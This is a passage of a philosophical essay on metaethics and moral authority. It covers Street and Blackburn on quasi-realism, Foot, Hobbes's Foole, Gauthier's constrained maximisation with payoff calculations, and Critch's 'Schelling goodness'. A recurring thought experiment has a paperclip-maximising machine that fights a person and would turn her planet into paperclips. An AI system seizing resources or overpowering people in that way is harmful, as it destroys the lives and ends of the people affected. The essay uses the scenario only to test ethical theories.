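Street argues that quasi-realists face the same problem about knowledge as realists. Suppose Ben thinks that kicking dogs would be wrong even if we believed it was right. Ann, who grew up in a harsher place, thinks it would be fine even if we believed it was wrong. Both think that there are moral truths that don't depend on what we believe. Street says that this shared view is enough for her evolutionary dilemma to apply to quasi-realists, and that they are no better placed to answer it than Parfit.

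Blackburn answers that Street has read too much into what Ben and Ann agree about. Each of them imagines having different feelings and keeps their actual ones. This doesn't commit them to moral truths that might lie beyond the reach of every living thing. He compares her argument to an old one about the senses, which moves from the fact that we sometimes misperceive things to the suggestion that everything we see might be an illusion.

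Blackburn thinks that to find out whether evolution led us towards moral truth, we should start with particular judgments we are sure of. He is sure that happiness is better than misery and that sympathy is good. Natural selection and culture could well have led people to value both, so in these cases they led us to the truth. He admits that he is using his own values to check his values, but says that no one can do anything else. Like sailors who repair a ship at sea by standing on some planks while they replace others, we can revise any of our values, but only by relying on the rest.

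He also turns the argument against Street. She accepts that people can be wrong about what is valuable when they haven't reflected enough, so she too must say that some things would be wrong even if we thought otherwise. If that is enough to raise the skeptical problem, she faces it too.

This counterattack seems to fail. On Street's theory, a truth about Alex's reasons can be independent of his present opinion but still depend on his deeper values, and that dependence explains how he could come to know it. Ben, however, wants to say that kicking dogs would be wrong whatever anyone's deeper values were.

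Blackburn's main answer is better, but it resembles realists' third-factor explanations and shares their limitation, which is that the moralist from the insect-like species could defend his devotion to the colony in the same way. Blackburn can sincerely say that this creature would be wrong. A realist who says the same is claiming that our values match an independent reality better than the creature's do, so Street can demand an explanation of the match. Blackburn doesn't need to explain the match because he doesn't claim that there is one.

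Blackburn escapes Street's problem only as long as "independent" means no more than he says it means. Many people believe they are saying more than that when they say cruelty would be wrong whatever we felt. They think the insect-like moralist is missing something, and that we aren't just condemning him by our own standards. If Blackburn tries to accommodate this belief too, he needs to give Street the same explanation that the realist does.

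So Ruth can become a quasi-realist without taking back anything she told Sam. She can say that he ought to clear the steps regardless of what he wants, that this is true, and that it would be true even if the whole village disagreed. But a quasi-realist with different attitudes could say just as firmly that Sam may stay by the fire.

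## What agents with different values can demand of one another

Carlsmith imagines a person and a machine meeting on an empty planet. The person wants to fill it with people who love one another, make things and understand the world. The machine is a paperclip maximiser, an artificial agent whose utility function counts only paperclips, and it wants to turn the whole planet into them. Both have coherent values that would survive any amount of reflection. Neither will divide the planet, trade or live alongside the other, so they fight.

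If subjectivists are right, a neutral outsider would have no more reason to take sides between a person who values love and a machine that wants paperclips than between that machine and one that wants staples. The person can say that love is good and paperclips are not, but the machine can say the reverse in its own sense of "good". A realist can add that the person is right, though the machine might accept this and carry on making paperclips. The two share no values, so any ought that binds them both must come from something else. Each wants something it could lose in a war, and several philosophers have tried to base an ought on that.

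### Volunteers

In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), the British philosopher Philippa Foot argued that nobody had shown that moral oughts give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. She suggested that decent people could treat morality as a system of hypothetical oughts, which give reasons only to people with the relevant aims.

Foot agreed with Kant that we don't withdraw a moral "should" when we learn that the hearer doesn't care, but she pointed out that the same is true of etiquette. Someone who receives a third-person invitation should, according to etiquette, answer it in the third person, even if they think the rule is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't take it back on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. Etiquette is a better comparison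 for Sam than chess because its rules apply even to people who never agreed to follow them.

We don't think that everyone has a reason to follow etiquette, and Foot asked what makes the moral "should" different. She found no good answer. If a man sees no reason to obey moral rules, she thought, we could convict him of "villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be irrational either, since on her account people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and a villain may achieve his. She suspected that the "binding force" of morality was only a feeling that strict teaching leaves behind. A person can feel that she has to keep a promise, although there may be no special sense in which she has to, just as she can feel as if she is falling without believing that she is moving downwards.

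Foot didn't think that admitting this would destroy morality. She thought Kant was wrong about human psychology when he held that people who aren't acting from duty are acting for their own happiness. A man may simply want other people to stop suffering, and he then has the virtue of charity whether or not he believes he has a duty to be charitable.

We lose a way of reaching people who don't care. Someone who stops caring about justice still morally ought to care, but this gives him no reason to. Foot said that people who try to settle the matter by stressing the word "ought" are trying to give it "a magic force". She thought the loss frightens us because we worry that we or other people might stop caring, and the categorical ought seems to give us some control. She answered with the example of Leningrad, which the German army besieged during the Second World War. Its citizens didn't seem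 troubled by the thought that only the loyalty they happened to feel stood between them and the Germans. People who care about liberty and justice could likewise think of themselves as volunteers.

She also thought this would be more honest. *Volunteers and Conscripts* (2020), a study of her early view, quotes her remark that there was "an element of deception in the official line about morality".

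The example of Leningrad is heartening, but the city's defenders shared a cause. Replying to an earlier version of Foot's proposal, Beck (1971), in *Mrs. Foot on the Sufficiency of Hypothetical Imperatives*, held that hypothetical oughts could form a working system of morality if the agent shared his desires or interests with others. The volunteers do not share their cause with the besieging army and so have no argument to offer it, and the person on the empty planet is in the same position with the machine.

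Foot later gave up the view. In a passage that *Furthering Philippa Foot* quotes, she says she had taken for granted that reasons had to be based on an agent's desires. Sam therefore can't cite her paper as evidence for that assumption, though he can still cite it against anyone who thinks the way we use moral words is enough to refute him.

### The Foole

Before 1972, Foot thought she needed to show that justice benefits the just person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot*, she argued in her early writings that justice generally serves our self-interest, not that it does so in every case. This kind of argument might give the machine a reason to be just, since it needs other agents not to interfere with its paperclips. But anyone making the argument has to explain why the machine should be just when injustice would serve it better.

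In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes has a character called the Foole raise this difficulty. Hobbes says that justice consists in keeping valid covenants (agreements). He thinks agreements become valid only where some power can compel people to keep them, and that nothing is unjust without such a power. On this view, the person and the machine can't wrong each other, because nobody governs their planet.

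Hobbes's Foole denies that justice exists. He thinks it reasonable to make agreements and then keep or break them, depending on which profits him more. *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* points out that the Foole is using Hobbes's own principle of self-interest, and that their views differ only slightly.

Hobbes replied to the Foole that nobody can survive without allies. A man who declares it reasonable to deceive the people who help him can't expect any group to take him in, except by mistake, and he would be foolish to stake his life on other people's mistakes. This is good advice for most people most of the time. But it only gives the Foole a reason not to cheat when the risk is too great, and he may sometimes know that the risk is worth taking.

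### Constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier gave a more ambitious answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He let agents have any utility functions, including ones that give no weight to anyone else, and tried to show that they should still keep fair agreements.

Suppose two strangers agree to exchange goods by leaving sealed boxes in different places. They will never meet again, and either could leave an empty box. The payoffs for each stranger are as follows:

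- He leaves an empty box and receives a full one: 1.
- Both leave full boxes: 2/3.
- Both leave empty boxes: 1/3.
- He leaves a full box and receives an empty one: 0.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other stranger leaves a full box, you get 1 by leaving an empty one and 2/3 by leaving a full one. If he leaves an empty box, you get 1/3 by leaving an empty one and 0 by leaving a full one. Two people who maximise their own payoffs therefore leave empty boxes and get 1/3 each, though they would each have got 2/3 if both had left full ones.

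Darwall (2022) explains that Gauthier takes such cases to show that the theory that it is always rational to maximise one's own utility is, in a way, self-defeating. People who follow it are likely to end up with less utility than people who follow a theory that tells them to keep mutually beneficial agreements, because others will often make such agreements only with people who keep them.

Gauthier therefore recommends becoming a *constrained maximiser*, who keeps a fair agreement if she expects the other party to keep it too. If she expects the other party to cheat, she pursues her own advantage. She would fill her box even if nobody could ever find out what she had done, so she isn't just protecting her reputation. She would fill it even after opening the other box and seeing that it was full, whereas a *straightforward maximiser* would then leave an empty box.

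### When constraint pays

Gauthier thought people were *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not with certainty. Whether an agent benefits from constraining the pursuit of its own utility depends on how accurately people make these judgments.

Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, half are straightforward maximisers, and people meet at random. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that, when a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for a cooperator but he recognises her as one and exploits her. In every other case both cheat and get 1/3.

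1. A constrained maximiser meets another half the time. With chance *p* they cooperate, and she gets 2/3 instead of 1/3. On average this adds 1/2 × *p* × 1/3, or *p*/6.
2. The other half of the time she meets a straightforward maximiser. With chance *q* he exploits her, and she gets 0 instead of 1/3. This costs her *q*/6 on average.
3. Her expected payoff is therefore 1/3 + *p*/6 − *q*/6.
4. A straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one half the time. With chance *q* he exploits her and gets 1 instead of 1/3, which adds 1/2 × *q* × 2/3, or *q*/3. His expected payoff is 1/3 + *q*/3.
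5. Constraint pays if *p*/6 − *q*/6 is greater than *q*/3. Multiplying by 6 gives *p* − *q* > 2*q*, so *p* must be more than three times *q*.

If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, the constrained maximiser has an expected utility of about 0.43 and the straightforward maximiser 0.40, so the constrained maximiser does better. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3, the constrained maximiser expects about 0.38 and the straightforward one about 0.43. The constrained maximiser still recognises others like her more often than not, but straightforward maximisers exploit her too often for constraint to be the better strategy.

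The threshold also depends on *r*, the share of the population who are constrained. By the same calculation, *p* must be more than (1 + 1/*r*) times *q*. That is eleven times *q* when one person in ten is constrained, and a little over twice *q* when nearly everyone is. Even with the favourable values of 0.8 and 0.2, constraint doesn't raise a person's expected utility unless more than a third of the population are constrained. Gauthier's argument therefore gives someone surrounded by cheats no reason to become honest before the others do, although it can give someone in an honest society a reason to stay honest.

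The calculation leaves out some complications, such as a constrained maximiser failing to recognise another who has recognised her, and so cheating someone cooperating in good faith. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds accidental exploitation to the model and examines what values *p* and *q* can take, but still finds the argument defective. It seems to apply only to a single actor who enters a population of people who follow simple rules, not to a population of rational actors. If everyone is choosing a disposition, nobody can treat the number of cooperators as fixed.

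### Fair terms

Even two constrained maximisers who trust each other have to agree on terms. Suppose Leila and Tom each care only about their own happiness. Leila can take one happy day for herself or give Tom two, and Tom can take one for himself or give Leila three. If they both take, they get one day each, while if they both give, Leila gets three and Tom gets two.

Tom may complain that this arrangement gains Leila two days and him only one. Gauthier measures each person's concession as the fraction of their largest possible gain that they give up, and he would choose the deal that makes the larger concession as small as possible. If Tom must end up with at least the one day he could get without a deal, the most Leila can expect is 3½ days, a gain of 2½. Similarly, if Leila must end up with at least her one day, the most Tom can expect is 2⅔, a gain of 1⅔. Under Gauthier's rule, each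 gives up a third of their largest possible gain, so Leila gets 2⅔ days and Tom about 2.1. They can achieve this if Leila always gives and Tom gives eight times out of nine.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule, which maximises the product of the two gains. Under this rule, Leila and Tom should both give every time. Each rule satisfies some attractive conditions that the other doesn't, and it isn't clear that an agent who just wants more happy days must accept either. Leila could demand nearly 3½ days and announce that she will refuse any deal that gets her less, and Tom could do something similar. They would then both go on taking, and end up with one day each.

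If a person and a machine would both rather share the planet than fight, they both have a reason to negotiate, but that reason doesn't determine how much of the planet each should get. If either would rather risk everything than share, there may be no bargain that both prefer to war.

### People with nothing to offer

Hume's *sensible knave* is harder to answer than the Foole. He thinks honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but cheats when he can do so safely. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an argument that would satisfy him. Hume thought honest people's peace of mind and sense of their own integrity were worth more than anything the knave could gain, but a sense of integrity is of no use to someone who doesn't mind being a knave.

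Gauthier can answer that people would see through the knave and refuse to deal with him. But a constrained maximiser has no reason to become honest towards people who will never detect her dishonesty, unless others would find out. The knave also won't treat *p* and *q* as fixed, because he can gain by learning to look trustworthy. Gauthier's view therefore seems to imply that a person can escape obligations to the people he deceives by learning to lie better.

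People who have little to offer are in a worse position. Carlsmith gives the example of two men, Big and Little, who can each create one happy day for himself or two for the other. Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about his own happiness, he has no reason to cooperate, because cooperation would bring him only two. Animals, people with severe disabilities and future generations may have even less to trade. Big will spare Little if he happens to love him, but Gauthier wanted a morality that didn't depend on love.

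Gauthier argues that before bargaining, an agent who intends to cooperate with others may not improve his own position by making them worse off than they would have been without him. Suppose Big and Little are stranded on an island, and Big beats Little to make him tend a garden. Big then offers to stop the beatings if Little will keep gardening voluntarily. Both would gain, but Gauthier thinks Little should hold out for the terms he could have got if the beatings had never started. That is a decent rule, but it is hard to see why Big should accept it if he only wants to maximise his utility. It also doesn't help Little when Big doesn't want to cooperate with him.

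If the machine on the empty planet is so powerful that the person is no threat to it and has nothing it could use, Gauthier's argument gives it no reason to leave her any land.

### Acting on a good disposition

Even where constraint benefits you, the benefit comes from *having* the disposition to constrain yourself. Once the other stranger has left a full box, filling your own leaves you a third of a unit worse off. According to *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 2009), Gauthier concludes that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme rather than choose whatever maximises one's utility. He also needs to show that it is rational to *act* on this disposition. *Preference's Progress* (1991) interprets him as doing so by judging a choice rational if it expresses a disposition that was worth adopting.

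This principle has strange results. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an eccentric offers you ten million dollars to press a button. For the next four hours, the button will dispose you to tear out a handful of your hair whenever somebody shouts "Eureka!" You press it and take the money, and then your flatmate shouts "Eureka!" It was worth acquiring the disposition, but that doesn't seem to make it rational to tear out your hair.

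Gauthier's defenders can point out that the eccentric paid you for pressing the button, whatever you did afterwards, while the stranger filled his box because he expected you to fill yours. This makes the stranger's case more like Newcomb's problem, where the predictor rewards people who will take only the closed box. The difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether you should fill your box, just as it doesn't settle how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem. A critic can reply that people are sometimes rewarded for being disposed to act irrationally. If "you ought to" means "this serves your utility function", we still need to know whether "this" refers to the act or the disposition.

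Gauthier also asks people to keep to terms they *would* have agreed to in a fair bargain, though they never bargained. But you surely have no reason to tear out your hair just because you would have accepted the eccentric's offer if he had made it. Gauthier replied that following such terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Many of us would like to live in such a society, but the paperclip maximiser wouldn't care whether it lived in one.

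### Command and counsel

If Gauthier's argument worked for everyone, it would show that people who do wrong are mistaken about their own advantage. That seems to leave out part of what we mean when we tell them to stop.

Carlsmith describes a group of bored men who go out one night to beat up a homeless man. They push him down when he tries to run and kick him until something breaks. If you came across them and said "Stop," you wouldn't just be telling them that you or the man would prefer them to stop. Nor would you be advising them that they would regret the beating if they understood themselves better.

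Darwall explains the difference using Hobbes's distinction between *command* and *counsel*. If someone is standing on your foot, you can tell him that the world would be better by his own standards if he moved. That is counsel, and he is free to ignore it. You can also tell him to get off your foot, which is a command, and you have the authority to give it because it is your foot. This authority doesn't depend on the power to make him obey, so the men in the alley have no right to ignore you even if they can laugh and carry on.

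Subjectivists can say that many cruel people, unlike the coherent Caligula, are mistaken by the standard of their own deeper values. But this only justifies advising them. Suppose Bob refuses chemotherapy that would save his life, and you know he wants to live more than he wants to avoid the treatment. He may be making a worse mistake by his own standards than the men in the alley are making by theirs. You can plead with him, but you don't seem to have the authority to order him into hospital. So the authority to tell the men to stop must come from something other than their mistake.

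Carlsmith argues that objective values alone don't explain this authority either. Suppose it is objectively true that everyone should maximise pleasure. You could correctly tell the men that they are failing to do so, but this would still be counsel, though about a different standard. Subjectivists picture the world as a collection of agents with different utility functions, and this sort of realist adds one more and calls it the true one. He hasn't yet explained why it binds anyone, or who may demand that others follow it. On the empty planet, the person might be objectively right about what is valuable and still have no authority to order the machine to leave.

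A realist can reply that there are more objective truths, for example that nobody may beat a man for fun and that the victim and any witness may demand that it stop. This reply is consistent, and it would explain their authority to make that demand if such truths exist. But these are truths about what people owe one another, so a realist who has argued only that some things are objectively valuable hasn't established them.

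Carlsmith suggests that subjectivists might explain some of this authority by appealing to cooperation. Agents who care about very different things have reason to support norms that let them pursue their ends without constantly fighting. When you tell the men to stop, you speak for these norms as well as for yourself. You also show the men a kind of respect, because you hold them to an agreement among agents instead of treating them like a tiger or an avalanche.

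This explains why "Stop" can be more than an expression of your own preferences, but it has the same limits as Gauthier's bargain. The norms have to protect people who can't help uphold them, and the homeless man may have nothing the others want. This account also seems to misidentify what is wrong with the beating. The beating is terrible because of what it does to him, and a broken agreement seems minor by comparison. Carlsmith admits that his suggestion doesn't capture his own reaction to such cruelty. If the machine has no reason to support the norms, a command that appeals to them gives it no reason to obey.

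### Schelling goodness

Agents who can't make an agreement might still be able to work out which norms they would converge on. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) develops this idea from the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people have agreed to meet in Paris during the day tomorrow but haven't chosen a place or time, and both know that the phones are down. Each tries to guess where the other will go. Critch expects most people to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon, because it is the most obvious choice and everybody expects everybody else to see that.

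Critch applies this to moral questions. In his thought experiment, members of every kind of successful civilisation are asked separately whether stealing is good or bad, and they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. An act is *Schelling-good* if most of them would answer "good". The term describes how they would answer in that game and doesn't imply that the act is good. "Stealing is bad" here means only that the fact that an act is stealing counts against it, so stealing may sometimes be justified.

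He argues that the respondents would answer that stealing is "bad". By stealing he means, roughly, taking resources from within another agent's boundaries without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. Any civilisation needs some of these expectations to be stable, or its members would spend most of their effort guarding what they have. Most intelligent beings could find this short argument. It is much harder to describe a flourishing civilisation whose main norm is that stealing is *good*. The respondents would notice this difference and expect the others to notice it, so they would settle on "bad".

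Critch's respondents converge because they are trying to, whereas in Wei Dai's first alternative, minds converge because there are facts about what everyone should value. Critch's respondents also needn't live by the answer they give. Critch recalls communities where everyone knew they were expected to call sex before marriage "bad", though most people there were having it.

A reader of Critch's essay objects that the answer depends on how we frame the question. A civilisation of raiders might find it unnatural to ask about stealing in general. They would ask separately about stealing from their own people and stealing from outsiders, and might expect the answers "bad" and "good". Critch replies that groups belong to larger systems, so stealing between groups damages the larger system in the same way that stealing within a group damages the group. This reply is good when the groups depend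 on one another, but weaker when one group is strong enough to take what it wants and never needs to trade.

The answer also depends on whom we ask. Critch gives more weight to larger civilisations, because norms that help a civilisation grow will have more adherents. But one reader suggests that if we count by resources, we should include bacteria, and single agents that have consumed their home planets. Another imagines a civilisation of many artificial agents that all serve one central intelligence. The central intelligence might shut down an agent and reclaim its resources whenever this was efficient, as programmers already do with AI coding agents. Such a civilisation might think stealing was good, or might never have needed a concept of stealing.

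Critch answers that we can ask the members of any very general population which populations *they* consider general, average their answers, and repeat the process. He thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would survive this process, but he calls this speculation. The process also needs a starting population, and he hasn't shown that every choice leads to the same result.

Even if the population is fixed, we may guess its answer wrongly. In Critch's example, 10% of respondents favour "good" for a simple reason, 20% favour "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% favour "good" for a reason too complex for us to understand. Looking only at the simple reasons, we would expect the answer to be "bad", though it might well be "good".

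Critch accepts that none of this derives an "ought" from an "is". He argues that agents with almost any goals have reason to take Schelling-good norms into account, because following them makes an agent easier to trust and gives it more potential partners. The person on the empty planet could point out that it is probably Schelling-bad to destroy another civilisation for its resources, and the machine could agree. If it expected to meet other civilisations and wanted to trade with them for metal, it might then have a reason to leave her alone, but if it expected to meet nobody else, it could still turn the planet into paperclips.
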